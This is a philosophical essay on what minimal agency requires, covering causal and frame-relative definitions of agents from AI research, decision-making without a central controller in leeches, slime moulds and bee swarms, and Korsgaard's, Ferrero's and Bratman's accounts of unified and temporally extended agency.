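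These may not really be norms. A candle flame also lasts only under certain conditions, but we don't think it ought to go on burning. Barrett argues more generally, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, that enactive theorists define value and normativity ambiguously. It is also unclear whose norms they are, because a habit can harm its host, as Egbert and Barandiaran point out. Each cigarette sustains a smoker's habit but damages her lungs, so smoking it meets the habit's norms and violates her own. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency or whether it takes a set of habits that regulate one another.

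Appealing to habits doesn't help with the bee or the chess program. A bee that dies of her first sting can't keep up a habit of stinging. The chess program would play just as well after a year switched off, so its playing doesn't maintain anything. Appealing to habits also makes agency depend more heavily on time, because a habit requires repetition. A system that made one decision and then vanished couldn't have a habit.

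### Ascribing beliefs and desires

Other criteria for agency don't mention survival. Daniel Dennett proposed one of the best known, which counts a system as an agent if the best way to predict what it does is to take the intentional stance and ascribe beliefs and desires to it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes this stance alongside the two other levels at which Dennett thought we can study a system. We take the physical stance when we examine its physical properties, and the design stance when we consider how it is built to work.

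Suppose you leave your queen undefended against the chess program. If you assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, you can predict that it will take the queen. Predicting this from the voltages in its circuits would be hopeless, and reading its code would take far too long. You could also say that a rock wants to reach the bottom of a hill, but this adds nothing to what you already know from gravity and the slope.

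One objection is that a stance's usefulness depends on who is predicting. Someone who could calculate every voltage wouldn't need to mention what the chess program wants. A defender can answer that this person would still miss something real, namely that the program would have found another way to win the queen if the pieces had stood elsewhere.

Whether a system that decides once and then vanishes could pass this test depends on what we want to predict. If we only want to predict what the system actually does, attributing beliefs and desires to it hardly helps. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *Discovering Agents* against a formal version of the idea, which counts a system as an agent if we can describe its behaviour more briefly by citing an objective. The description of a single choice between two options is already so short that citing an objective can't shorten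 it. But if we also want to predict what the system would have done in other circumstances, even a single decision can fit a rich pattern of beliefs and desires.

The intentional stance requires a system's behaviour to be coherent enough to predict from one set of beliefs and desires, but any mechanism can produce that behaviour, including one with no internal unity. For example, a committee whose members are in conflict can count as an agent if the letters it sends are consistent.

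### Would it have chosen differently?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent causally, without relying on what an observer finds useful. They say, roughly, that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be just the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

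Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse sets off left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose only with probability *p* and slips to the other side with probability 1 − *p*. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. If the mouse sets off right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Let *q* be 0.9, and compare a world where the mouse usually goes where it means to with one where it usually slips:

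| | Sets off right | Sets off left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ice (*p* = 0.75) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Very slippery ice (*p* = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice goes right on ordinary ice, but on slippery ice it sets off left in order to slide right. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does equally well on ordinary ice, but it isn't an agent, because it still goes right when the ice is slippery. If we make the chance of finding cheese the same everywhere, the first mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

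This test keeps something like the options and control clauses of the persistence criterion but drops the stakes clause, so it doesn't matter whether the mouse needs the cheese to live.

The test works only if the mouse is aware of the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it could learn by facing the same ice over many trials, which would require it to last through them. But one can simply tell a person that the ice is slippery. So a system that already knew about the ice, chose once and then vanished could satisfy the definition, because it would have chosen differently if the ice had been different.

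The results for simple systems are more surprising. A thermostat isn't an agent by this test, because it would keep switching as before if its heater were replaced with a cooling unit. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same about most trained systems whose policies have stopped changing. The bee may be a similar case. If stings no longer drove bears away, an individual bee would probably keep stinging, and only later generations would change. The agent would then be the bee together with natural selection, so the test wouldn't suit someone who wants to count the bee herself as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues' version is less strict, because it treats adaptation as a matter of degree and allows it to happen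 through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others.

The definition requires very little unity. A system that makes only one decision has nothing to unify. When there are several, Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns decisions that serve the same objective to the same agent. It therefore wrongly classifies a person and a robot with a shared goal as one agent, a fault the researchers acknowledge and hope to fix. They don't ask whether anything inside the system brings its decisions together.

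*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic difficulty. Kenton and colleagues' procedure needs a causal diagram with separate "mechanism" variables, such as one for how slippery the ice is and one for the mouse's policy. But we can draw essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, and the procedure finds an agent only if they are included. Kenton and colleagues can reply that the variables are more than notation, because each must come with a way to measure and change it. This reply seems right for the mouse, since we can sand the ice and rerun the trials. It is less convincing when nobody has said what experiment would change the mechanism.

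### Agency relative to a frame

Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to act from rewards, assumes much of this. Its standard model separates an agent from its environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ.

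The sum of rewards can have just one term, so a system that decides once and then vanishes fits the diagram, though it has no time to learn. The diagram also doesn't test for unity, because whoever draws it assumes a single agent by including one policy and one reward.

Abel and colleagues, who work in reinforcement learning themselves, argue that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency, largely from the 2009 definition, and claim that we can judge each one only relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments about what to count:

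- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and which policy is best can depend on where we draw it.
- **Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the movement comes from the ball and its operator. To establish this, we need a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their method finds an agent depends on which variables the model includes.
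- **Goal.** We can describe any behaviour as pursuing some goal. If every outcome is worth exactly zero, no action is better than any other, so whatever a system does is optimal. We therefore need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptivity.** A policy that responds to a red light by stopping and a green light by going is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't adaptive if we require the policy itself to change.

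Since agency requires all four, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is also relative to a frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof for later work.

They show convincingly that we have to make choices before we can apply the conditions. They also claim that these choices are arbitrary, which is less clear. How much something weighs depends on whether we include the stick, but that doesn't make weight a matter of perspective. "Adaptive" looks more like an ambiguous word, because once we say which kind of change we mean, the facts about the policy settle whether it applies. Many goals fit any given stretch of behaviour, but many theories also fit any given set of data, and we don't usually infer that none of them is true. Experiments like the one with the ice can rule out some goals.

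The biological accounts also help here, since a self-maintaining cell has a boundary and a goal that no observer chose. Abel and colleagues could answer that treating self-maintenance as the relevant goal is one more commitment. Still, the cell example is probably the best argument for a survival test. Anyone who drops the test has to find something else that determines where an agent ends and what it is trying to do.

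### What makes it the same agent?

Something that acts more than once needs an identity across time as well as a boundary in space. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, examines the standard model of an agent interacting with its environment, which has one variable for the agent's state at each step and another for the environment's. This assumes that there is an agent at every step, and that the variable at step five belongs to the same agent as the one at step four. Biehl says that modellers usually take both kinds of identity, across space and across time, as given "without any justification". *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) also points out that the standard model assumes that agents and environments are interacting processes.

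Biehl illustrates the problem with the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, occupying different cells as they go. If two gliders collide and one comes out, the rule doesn't determine whether it is the first, the second or a new one.

Biehl's solution is to look for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. The parts can be cells at different times as well as in different places. For a pattern *x* and a way of dividing it into parts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, he compares the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

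log [ P(*x*) / (P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂) × …) ].

Suppose that two cells are each black half the time. If they always match, both are black with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the value (using base-2 logarithms) is 1. If they are independent, the value is 0. A pattern is a single entity if the value is positive for every way of dividing it up. A soap bubble also passes this test, so passing it doesn't show that something is an agent.

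By Biehl's definition of action, an entity acts at a given step if a different entity could have been in exactly the same surroundings and gone on to a different next state. This takes only two successive steps, so something could act and then immediately vanish. He thinks we need identity over a longer period to attribute a sequence of actions to one entity, which seems necessary for revealing that it has a goal. That is a reason to require the entity to persist over time if we want to know what it is pursuing, but its decisions needn't cohere with one another.

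### Are some frames better than others?

Even if agency is relative to a frame, some frames may be better than others. MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is relative to the variables in a model. They imagine a Mr Jones who turns on his sprinkler to keep his grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be free to walk around his garden. We would still call him an agent, because the model leaves out most of what he can do. A model that includes his walking is better.

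Kenton and colleagues say that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable. Its possible values should be mutually exclusive and cover every outcome, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea could also become a principle for choosing frames, by favouring those that predict or explain the most, although they think it is unclear which principles are defensible. By that standard, we can at least reject one of their own examples, a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, because attributing that goal to the rock predicts nothing.

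These rules sometimes leave more than one frame. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which one part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. The two parts are separate agents with different objectives in a detailed model, but the whole system is one agent in a coarser model. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, so there may be no further fact about how many agents there really are. But once we have chosen a model, whether something in it would have changed its policy doesn't depend on the observer.

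## Does choosing one action require a single decider?

When a system has competing tendencies and can't act on all of them, it has to settle on one action. A hungry animal that sees a predator, for example, can't feed and flee at once. Biologists have described animals, and even a single giant cell, that settle on one course of action without any part being in charge. Korsgaard's 1989 essay contains an influential argument for a different view, that something inside an agent must weigh the options and decide, so every agent needs unity at a time.

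### From one body to one standpoint

Korsgaard wrote the essay in reply to Derek Parfit, who held that a person's existence is just the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. On this view, it is hard to say what makes you one person even now. Korsgaard answers that you are unified for practical reasons, which hold whatever the metaphysics turns out to be. For a single moment, her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

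1. You have motives that conflict.
2. You have to act, and you have only one body to act with.
3. So the conflict has to end in one course of action.
4. When you settle it by deliberating, you think of yourself as something over and above your desires that chooses which of them to act on.
5. To choose in this way, you need a principle or way of choosing that you regard as expressing yourself, and that gives you reasons to act on one desire instead of another.
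6. So you identify with such a principle, and this unifies you as an agent.

Only options that exclude each other need settling, so even the claim that the conflict has to end in one course of action is slightly too strong. You can read, tap your foot and feel thirsty all at once. Korsgaard mentions a real split-brain patient, whose hemispheres could no longer communicate in the normal way. He once tried to hug his wife with one arm and fend her off with the other. His body could start both actions, though it would accomplish very little if it kept doing this.

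The gap between steps 3 and 4 is larger. Because a person has only one body, the conflict has to end in one course of action, but it can end without deliberation. Someone who hesitates between two identical tins on a shelf may find her hand closing on one. Korsgaard also allows that even when you deliberate, your strongest desire may in fact win, but she argues that you don't think of it that way while you are deciding. The standpoint therefore comes from how a choice looks to someone who deliberates, not from the need to do one thing at a time.

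This is an objection to using the essay to show that anything that acts must have a standpoint. It doesn't count against the essay's account of persons, since persons do deliberate.

### Three meanings of "unity"

"Unity" could mean any of three things here:

- **One output.** The system takes only one of its exclusive options at a time.
- **One mechanism.** A single part of the system takes in the competing tendencies, compares them and selects one.
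- **One standpoint.** The selection comes from a set of aims, values and commitments that belongs to the system as a whole.

A system whose options are mutually exclusive must produce one output, but it doesn't need a single mechanism or standpoint to do so. In a tug-of-war, the rope moves only one way at a time, although nothing in the game compares how hard the teams pull. A thermostat has one output and one mechanism but no standpoint. A couple who have talked over where to live may share a standpoint on that question even though it came from two brains.

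Korsgaard would accept the example of the couple. She says that two people who can communicate can become a single agent for a given activity, and she explains split-brain patients similarly. These patients behave normally in everyday life because their hemispheres find other ways to communicate. If the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right one feels the tug and looks too. She concludes that this kind of coordination doesn't require a common subject of experience.

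So she needs one standpoint but not one mechanism, and finding animals without a central decider wouldn't refute her. Such animals are a problem for anyone who infers a central decider from the fact that an animal does one thing at a time. Huang and Bechtel (2020), in *A Phylogenetic Perspective on Distributed Decision-Making Mechanisms*, attribute a view like this to much of cognitive science. On this "classical conception", one mechanism in the prefrontal cortex, between perception and movement, makes decisions consciously and deliberately. Many researchers have criticised parts of this conception, but Huang and Bechtel say the debate still assumes a hierarchy in which lower mechanisms only supply the higher ones with information and carry out their decisions.

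### Control with nothing at the top

In a hierarchy, local controllers report to a smaller number of controllers above them, and one controller at the top directs all the rest. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*, agree that this would keep an organism's activities coherent, but they think it has a serious drawback, because the top controller would need enough information to choose the right response in every situation the organism might meet. It would be a very sophisticated homunculus (a little person inside the organism), and we would still have to explain how the homunculus decides.

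The alternative is heterarchical control, in which many local controllers influence one another and none is at the top. Mechanism A might control B, while B controls C and C controls A. Bechtel and Bich admit that most arrangements of this kind wouldn't keep an organism alive. They think the ones we find in living things work because evolution has eliminated the failures.

According to Huang and Bechtel, bacteria have separate control mechanisms for separate decisions, such as whether to swim on or tumble, and whether to turn into a spore. So no single mechanism makes all of a bacterium's decisions, but a single mechanism may still make each one. When *E. coli* swims, for example, its various receptors all affect the motors through the same protein.

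*Model Organisms for Studying Decision-Making* (Huang, Bich and Bechtel, 2021) looks at several animals with simple nervous systems, including the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, which swims by contracting its bell. A ring of neurons around the bell sets the rhythm, which is slow by default. Signals from the tentacles can set off much stronger contractions for escape, and the animal briefly stops swimming when it eats. Biologists have identified fourteen neural control mechanisms that influence the ring. In another species, any one of four circuits is enough to stop the swimming. The ring's main job is to coordinate the contractions, and which kind of swimming it produces depends on the circuits acting on it. That is a reason not to call the ring the decider, even though all these influences pass through it.

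Researchers have mapped nearly all the neurons and connections in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but they can't predict what the worm will do from the map alone. The same sensory neuron can lead the worm to back away or to gather with others, depending on how a receptor for a signalling molecule, called a neuromodulator, affects a neuron further along. Neuromodulators spread through the body, and their levels reflect its condition. They can therefore change a decision without any central part receiving information about that condition.

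The medicinal leech is a clearer case of an animal producing one output without a single mechanism. It can swim or crawl, and the choice depends on 21 ganglia along its body, each a cluster of about 400 neurons. To study how a ganglion settles on one of the two, Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan used stimuli that were equally likely to produce either and recorded from neurons in an exposed ganglion. Activity in some of the neurons varied until it fell into one of two stable patterns, which then triggered swimming or crawling.

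Different ganglia can settle on different actions, but Huang and Bechtel say that the connections between them get the whole leech to do one thing. The recordings provide more evidence about how one ganglion settles on an action than about how all 21 settle on the same one. Still, the leech doesn't seem to need a central command. Its general condition also affects what it does. Serotonin makes swimming more likely, dopamine makes crawling more likely, and a feeding leech ignores touches that would otherwise make it move.

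Vertebrates fit this picture less well. The lamprey, a jawless fish, is as distantly related to us as any vertebrate, yet it shares the basic layout of our basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. By default, the output neurons of the basal ganglia inhibit the regions that produce movement. Signals from many parts of the brain compete along two pathways, one that strengthens this inhibition and one that lifts it. The basal ganglia thus free one region to act while suppressing its neighbours.

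Mid-twentieth-century experiments on cats showed that the basal ganglia are important for starting behaviour. When researchers cut off both the cortex and the basal ganglia from the lower brain, the cats could perform individual behaviours under electrical stimulation, but they didn't start any in response to their surroundings. When the researchers spared the basal ganglia, the cats ate, drank, groomed themselves and moved about.

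The basal ganglia look a lot like a single mechanism for choosing. Bechtel and Bich say that they "are not themselves in control", and Huang and colleagues say that they can't evaluate the options and depend on evaluations from across the brain. That is probably true, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the leech evidence does. Vertebrates evaluate options in many parts of the brain, but much of the selecting may still happen in the basal ganglia.

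### A cell that spreads towards food

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons. In its feeding stage, it is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and it can cover more than 900 square centimetres. Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, describe processes that could settle where it goes:

1. Chemical oscillations in each region of the cell help to drive fluid through a network of veins.
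2. A region that touches something attractive oscillates faster, and one that touches something harmful oscillates more slowly.
3. Each region can draw its neighbours into its own rhythm.
4. Veins that carry more fluid grow thicker at the expense of others, so the cell's mass shifts towards the food.

No region of the mould has to survey the options for this to work. But Beekman and Latty only suspect that the oscillations mainly drive the mould's behaviour, and they say it is still unclear how oscillations process information.

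The evidence about what the mould can do is better. Nakagaki and colleagues filled a maze with it and offered it two sources of food. After four hours, most of the moulds had connected the two by the shortest path. Latty and Beekman put one food source in light, which damages the cell. The mould would feed there only if the food was five times as concentrated as the food in the dark. Its parts somehow trade off food against danger.

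The slime mould also doesn't always have to choose. Dussutour and colleagues offered it eleven diets at once, none of which was adequate alone. The mould spread over several of them in proportions that gave it the balance of protein and carbohydrate it needed. Unlike a pigeon, which can peck in only one place at a time, a slime mould can feed in several, so those options aren't exclusive for it. How much unity a system needs at any one time depends partly on what its body can do at once.

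### How a near-tie can end in one winner

Simple arithmetic shows how competing parts can produce one winner without any of them comparing the options. Suppose that options A and B each have some amount of support, such as the number of neurons firing for it. At each step, the support for an option grows by half, because active neurons excite others. It also falls by half of the other option's support, because the two groups inhibit each other:

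- new A = 1.5 × A − 0.5 × B
- new B = 1.5 × B − 0.5 × A

Support can't fall below zero, and the system acts on an option once its support reaches 100. If A starts with 51 and B with 49, this happens:

| Step | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| 1 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 2 | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| 3 | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| 4 | 66 | 34 | 32 |
| 5 | 82 | 18 | 64 |
| 6 | 114 | 0 | 114 |

At step 6, the formula gives B a value of −14, which counts as zero, and the system does A. We can see why by combining the two equations. If we add them, the total stays the same from one step to the next. If we subtract one from the other, the lead doubles:

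new A − new B = 2 × (A − B).

The inhibition limits the system to one output. Without it, A would go from 51 to 76.5 to about 115, and B from 49 to 73.5 to about 110. Both would pass 100 at the second step, and the system would try to take both actions. With the inhibition, an exact tie of 50 to 50 would last forever, but in a real system a small random change would soon give one side a lead.

Each side subtracts half of its rival's support whether it is ahead or behind, and neither ever registers which of them has more, so the subtraction is not a comparison of the options. If we counted A and B together as a single mechanism, any system whose parts interact to produce one output would have one mechanism, and requiring one mechanism would add almost nothing to requiring one output.

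### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

Honeybee swarms use a similar process. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby, while several hundred scouts look for a new nest site. A scout that finds a site performs a waggle dance to advertise it and recruit other scouts. Seeley (2011) and his colleagues studied how scouts interrupt one another's dances. A scout butts her head against the dancer and gives a short vibration called a stop signal. One signal usually has no immediate effect, but the more of them a dancer receives, the more likely she is to stop.

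In their main experiment, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes and offered each a choice of two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and scouts that visited the other with yellow. They filmed the dances and used a microphone to detect the stop signals. While the swarms were choosing, the dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own colour.

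In two more swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26% of 38 dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% of 74 dancers when there were two boxes. Once a swarm had chosen between two boxes, scouts no longer singled out their rivals. Dancers received 185 signals from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own. The researchers think the signals then help end all dancing, so that every scout is with the cluster when it flies off.

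In the numerical example, growth corresponds to recruitment by dancing, and inhibition corresponds to the stop signals. In the team's more elaborate model, when the sites were equally good and scouts signalled to all dancers, the swarm stayed stuck, with equal numbers of scouts committed to each site. When scouts targeted their rivals and signalled often enough, the swarm settled on one of the sites at random. If one site was sufficiently better, the swarm settled on it, although no scout in the model had to compare the two.

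The experiment supports the model's assumption that scouts target their rivals, but it doesn't directly test whether this breaks deadlocks. That would require preventing the signals in a real swarm and seeing whether it got stuck. The evidence that the signals end dances is also indirect, but fairly good. In 109 dances on three other swarms, signals came towards the end of a dance more often than expected by chance, even when the dance was long. This counts against the possibility that dancers simply become more likely both to stop and to receive signals as time goes on, because long dances would then have attracted many signals by the middle.

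### Is the outcome something the whole system did?

A Kantian can accept all this evidence and deny that it is relevant to action. In *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant*, first published in 1999, Korsgaard (2008) contrasts two models of the soul. In the "combat model", which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are independent sources of motivation that fight for control. In the "constitutional model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different roles, like the branches of a government. On this model, an action is a person's own because it comes from her constitution, and so from her as a whole, rather than from some force at work in her.

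Mutual inhibition is a simple form of combat in which one process suppresses the other and nothing represents the two together. So Korsgaard could say that the leech's swimming results from processes inside it, like the movement of the rope in a tug-of-war, but isn't something the leech does.

This seems right about the numerical example, which involves only two quantities, but it is less convincing about the leech. Frankfurt's point about spiders applies here too, because a leech that swims differs from one that a stream carries along, whether or not leeches have standpoints. In her 1989 essay, Korsgaard says that we can distinguish actions from mere behaviour only from the practical point of view, the one we take when we decide what to do. But she also describes a hunting animal stalking her prey, who in a practical sense "knows exactly what she is doing" even though she is aware only of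 her surroundings. If the animal knows this, her stalking does not seem to be something that merely happens to her.

Perhaps, then, a movement can belong to the whole organism because the organism is integrated. Bechtel and Bich ask in what sense an organism does something if one of its mechanisms always explains how it happens. Part of their answer is that the organism's mechanisms build and maintain one another. Its control mechanisms also share information, as Bich and Bechtel (2022) explain in detail in *Control Mechanisms*. When several of them use the same signals, one measurement can affect many responses, each of which can also depend on many other measurements. Bechtel and Bich don't think the organism is an extra thing with powers of its own.

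Orexin neurons in mammals' brains help coordinate behaviour that no single controller directs. Researchers first knew them for promoting eating and later found that they also help wake an animal. They receive signals from many other control mechanisms and send signals to many more, so when a mammal wakes and looks for food, its behaviour can reflect its fat reserves, the state of its stomach and the time of day.

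On this view, a movement belongs to the whole organism if it depends in the right way on the organism's other needs and activities. A knee-jerk doesn't depend on them much, since a tap below the kneecap produces it almost regardless of what else the person is doing or wants. The leech's swimming depends on them more, because the leech would have stayed still if it had been feeding.

Integration can't be enough for action. When your blood sugar rises, your pancreas releases more insulin and your liver responds by storing glucose. This process is well integrated with the rest of your body, but it isn't something you *do*. One could exclude it by adding Barandiaran and colleagues' condition that an agent must actively regulate its exchange with its surroundings. More integration isn't always better, either. Bich and Bechtel point out that shared signals can prevent an organism from responding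 specifically to one condition, so even *E. coli* has to keep some of its control mechanisms partly separate. An account of agency based on integration would have to specify how much is enough, and there may be no precise answer.

A Kantian might also point to the woman who spends the rent on lottery tickets because of a compulsion she hates. She remembers where the shop is, brings the money and avoids the traffic on the way, so her behaviour is well integrated. Yet it doesn't come from any principle that she regards as expressing herself. This shows that integration is a poor account of autonomy. But she is still acting, so the example favours integration over a standpoint as an account of minimal agency.

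Human deliberation may not need a controller at the top either. Huang and colleagues accept that people sometimes consciously represent their alternatives and evaluate them by norms they believe they chose. They suggest that these norms may work through loops between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, as part of the same distributed system. This is speculative, but it fits well with Korsgaard's insistence that the deliberative standpoint isn't a separate entity inside us. Someone choosing between two jobs could decide from a single standpoint even if no single part of her brain makes the decision.

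## In what ways can agency extend over time?

Someone may choose between two jobs in an afternoon, but having the career she chose takes years of further action. A swimming bacterium also acts for more than an instant, though it never chose anything about its future. Ferrero distinguishes two kinds of temporal extension, lasting over time and caring about distant outcomes. An agent can have either, both or neither, which gives four basic forms of agent.

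### Lasting and looking ahead

A pure momentary agent exists for only a moment and cares only about what is going on then. Ferrero uses "moment" to mean the shortest time in which the agent can do anything, so even this agent isn't strictly instantaneous. For example, a creature might come into being beside a button, press it because it likes the sound of the click, and vanish. The press might set off a siren an hour later, but the creature doesn't foresee this and wouldn't care.

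If the creature lasted but still cared only about the present, it would be a simple continuous agent, like the pigeon pecking at the nearest seeds. The pigeon repeats one kind of action, but different kinds of action can also build on one another, when one step leaves an animal or its surroundings ready for the next. Ferrero thinks very complex sequences can arise this way, and that natural selection can favour them because they benefit the animal. But he calls their extension over time "adventitious", because the animal doesn't hold the sequence together by understanding it.

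Suppose instead that the creature lasts only a moment but can foresee distant outcomes and care about them. It can choose what to do by working out what will follow, and even make a plan with many stages. Ferrero calls such a plan "ballistic" because the creature can launch it but can't steer it afterwards. Engineers who can't directly control the landing of a Mars rover are in a similar position, and we still say that the landing did or didn't go to plan. The creature might leave instructions for other momentary agents, but it couldn't make sure that those agents followed them. If they did the right things for unrelated reasons, the plan would succeed by luck.

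An agent of the fourth form both lasts and plans. A gardener sows beans in spring because she wants to eat them in summer, and she is still there to water them. If a late frost kills the seedlings, she can sow again.

### Acting only in the present

An agent can act and decide only in the present, however long it lives. In April, a gardener can't do the watering her beans will need in July. She can put a timer on a hose, or she can count on watering them herself when July comes. She can also decide in April what to do in July, but when July comes, she can keep that decision or drop it.

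Philosophers often use the term "time-slice" for a person as she is at one moment or over a very short interval. Ferrero speaks instead of "temporal selves", each of which covers the brief stretch that we experience as now. He chooses this term because a temporal self isn't a frozen snapshot. It moves along as time passes and soon becomes a past self.

This is why Ferrero thinks that lasting and planning together are not enough for fully extended agency. The gardener can start the plan in April, but she has to carry it out in July. If she has stopped caring about vegetables by then, her plan is little better than a ballistic one, even though she is still the same person.

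Parfit's Russian nobleman is a young socialist who expects to lose his ideals as he grows old. He will still exist in old age, and he can plan ahead. He could also use a legal document to bind his older self, but he would then be managing that self much as he might manage an unreliable relative.

Ferrero thinks the fact that the two men are the same person can't settle whether the older man will keep to the plan. If "the same person" means that an unbroken series of physical or mental states connects them, they are the same person, but the older man's values could still have changed completely. If it means that they share a practical standpoint (the aims, values and commitments from which they decide), they aren't the same person until the older man accepts the young man's standpoint, so their being the same person can't be his reason for accepting it.

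On Ferrero's account, for an agent to be fully extended, each of its temporal selves must take up a standpoint that it shares with earlier and later selves. He calls this temporal identification. Most adults do it by default and notice it only when something like a religious conversion puts their standpoint in question.

The shared standpoint needn't cover a whole life. Ferrero imagines "day-to-day agents" who live in stable conditions and have no concerns beyond the next 24 hours. If asked about saving for a pension, one of them might treat her elderly self as a separate party to cooperate with. Ferrero doesn't think this is necessarily a mistake. By "fully extended", then, he means the richest form of agency, and someone can lack it and still be an agent.

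### Following a trail and building a house

Activities also extend over time in different ways. Ferrero contrasts following a trail of breadcrumbs, which is merely continuous, with building a house, which is unified. If you follow the trail, you look for the next crumb each time you reach one, and don't need to know where the trail leads. But a builder leaves a gap in a wall because a door will go there, and lays the pipes before the floor that will cover them.

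In *What good is a diachronic will?* (2008), Ferrero points out that interruptions affect the two kinds of activity differently. If you stop halfway along a trail, you have still walked half of it, but if a mason stops before placing the keystone of an arch, the arch may collapse into a heap of stones.

He also describes a driver who must choose between two highways to the same city. She compares their length, traffic and scenery, and takes one. After that, she only has to stay in her lane and follow the traffic. She considered the whole journey when she chose the route, but she can finish the drive without considering it again. An agent who starts a long activity with a plan can therefore carry on without using the plan.

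An activity can be unified without having an end point. Some pieces of music could in principle go on forever, but the performer still has to shape each passage so that its harmonies resolve properly. An activity can also have an end point without being unified, as when someone follows a trail of breadcrumbs that may well come to an end.

Ferrero says that merely continuous activity can produce a bird's nest or a beehive but not a house. The product seems a poor guide to how it was made, though, because a builder following a long enough series of local cues could in principle produce a very complicated structure. We would learn more from what the builder does when something goes wrong. Someone who understands the whole house can see that a misplaced pipe means moving the bathroom, whereas a builder that follows local cues can only respond to what is in front of it.

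### What a plan settles

Michael Bratman's planning theory is the most influential account of how people manage unified activities. It treats intentions about the future as a distinct kind of mental state and explains them by their function. Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to visit her sister on Saturday. The visit had been one option among several, but her decision settles what she will do that day. As Bratman puts it in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), prior partial plans settle practical questions.

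Her decision changes what she thinks about for the rest of the week:

- She now has to work out how to get there, so the intention gives her a new problem to solve.
- It also rules things out. If a friend invites her to lunch on Saturday, she can say no without comparing the lunch with the visit.
- She and other people can rely on it. Her sister can buy food for two, and she can arrange to collect a borrowed coat while she is there.

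The plan is partial because on Monday she hasn't chosen a train or a seat. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously*, a 2022 paper on cognitive systems, gives the similar example of intending to go to the bakery later. It describes intentions as storing the results of deliberation, and allows a plan's steps to be as vague as "later" or as definite as a time and a place. The woman can fill in the details when she has a timetable, as long as they fit together and get her to her sister's.

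In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum argues that many of the ends we pursue are long-term and only partly specify what would count as achieving them. For example, someone who sets out to write a good novel doesn't know in advance exactly what she is trying to write.

A plan is useful only if it is reasonably stable. If the woman reopened the question every morning, she would have to compare all her options for Saturday again, and her sister couldn't count on her coming. Bratman argues that we need plans because we have little time and attention for deliberation, and because we need to coordinate with other people and with ourselves at other times. An agent that could think through everything instantly and without effort would have much less need to decide in advance.

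Bratman takes stability to be a rational resistance to reconsidering, which still allows for changing one's mind if, say, the sister falls ill. He emphasises that we usually don't decide whether to reconsider, but have habits of letting some matters rest and reopening others. He argues that if such a habit serves someone well overall, she can be rational in not reconsidering even when reconsidering would have turned out better. He restricts the argument to avoid a version of what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is keeping to a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better.

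In a 2008 paper, Ferrero disagrees with Bratman about why planning matters. He classes Bratman's theory with those on which planning is valuable because it helps us satisfy more of our preferences, and more efficiently. Ferrero thinks the main benefit of planning is that it makes unified activities possible. The two views may be closer than this suggests, because Bratman later wrote, in a handbook Ferrero edited, that we ultimately bother with planning because it supports how we organise our activity over time.

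### Are long projects a series of immediate choices?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that intentions about the future explain much. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference paper, sets out both sides using the example of someone who spends half a day assembling furniture. On the immediate view, she only ever decides what to do next, and she continues because the next step keeps looking worthwhile. On the future-directed view, she can decide in advance to build the whole thing, and that decision helps her keep going.

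Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, defends a version of the immediate view in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). According to the summary in *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), Sripada holds that people consult representations of value at each decision and that their intentions do little to explain what they do.

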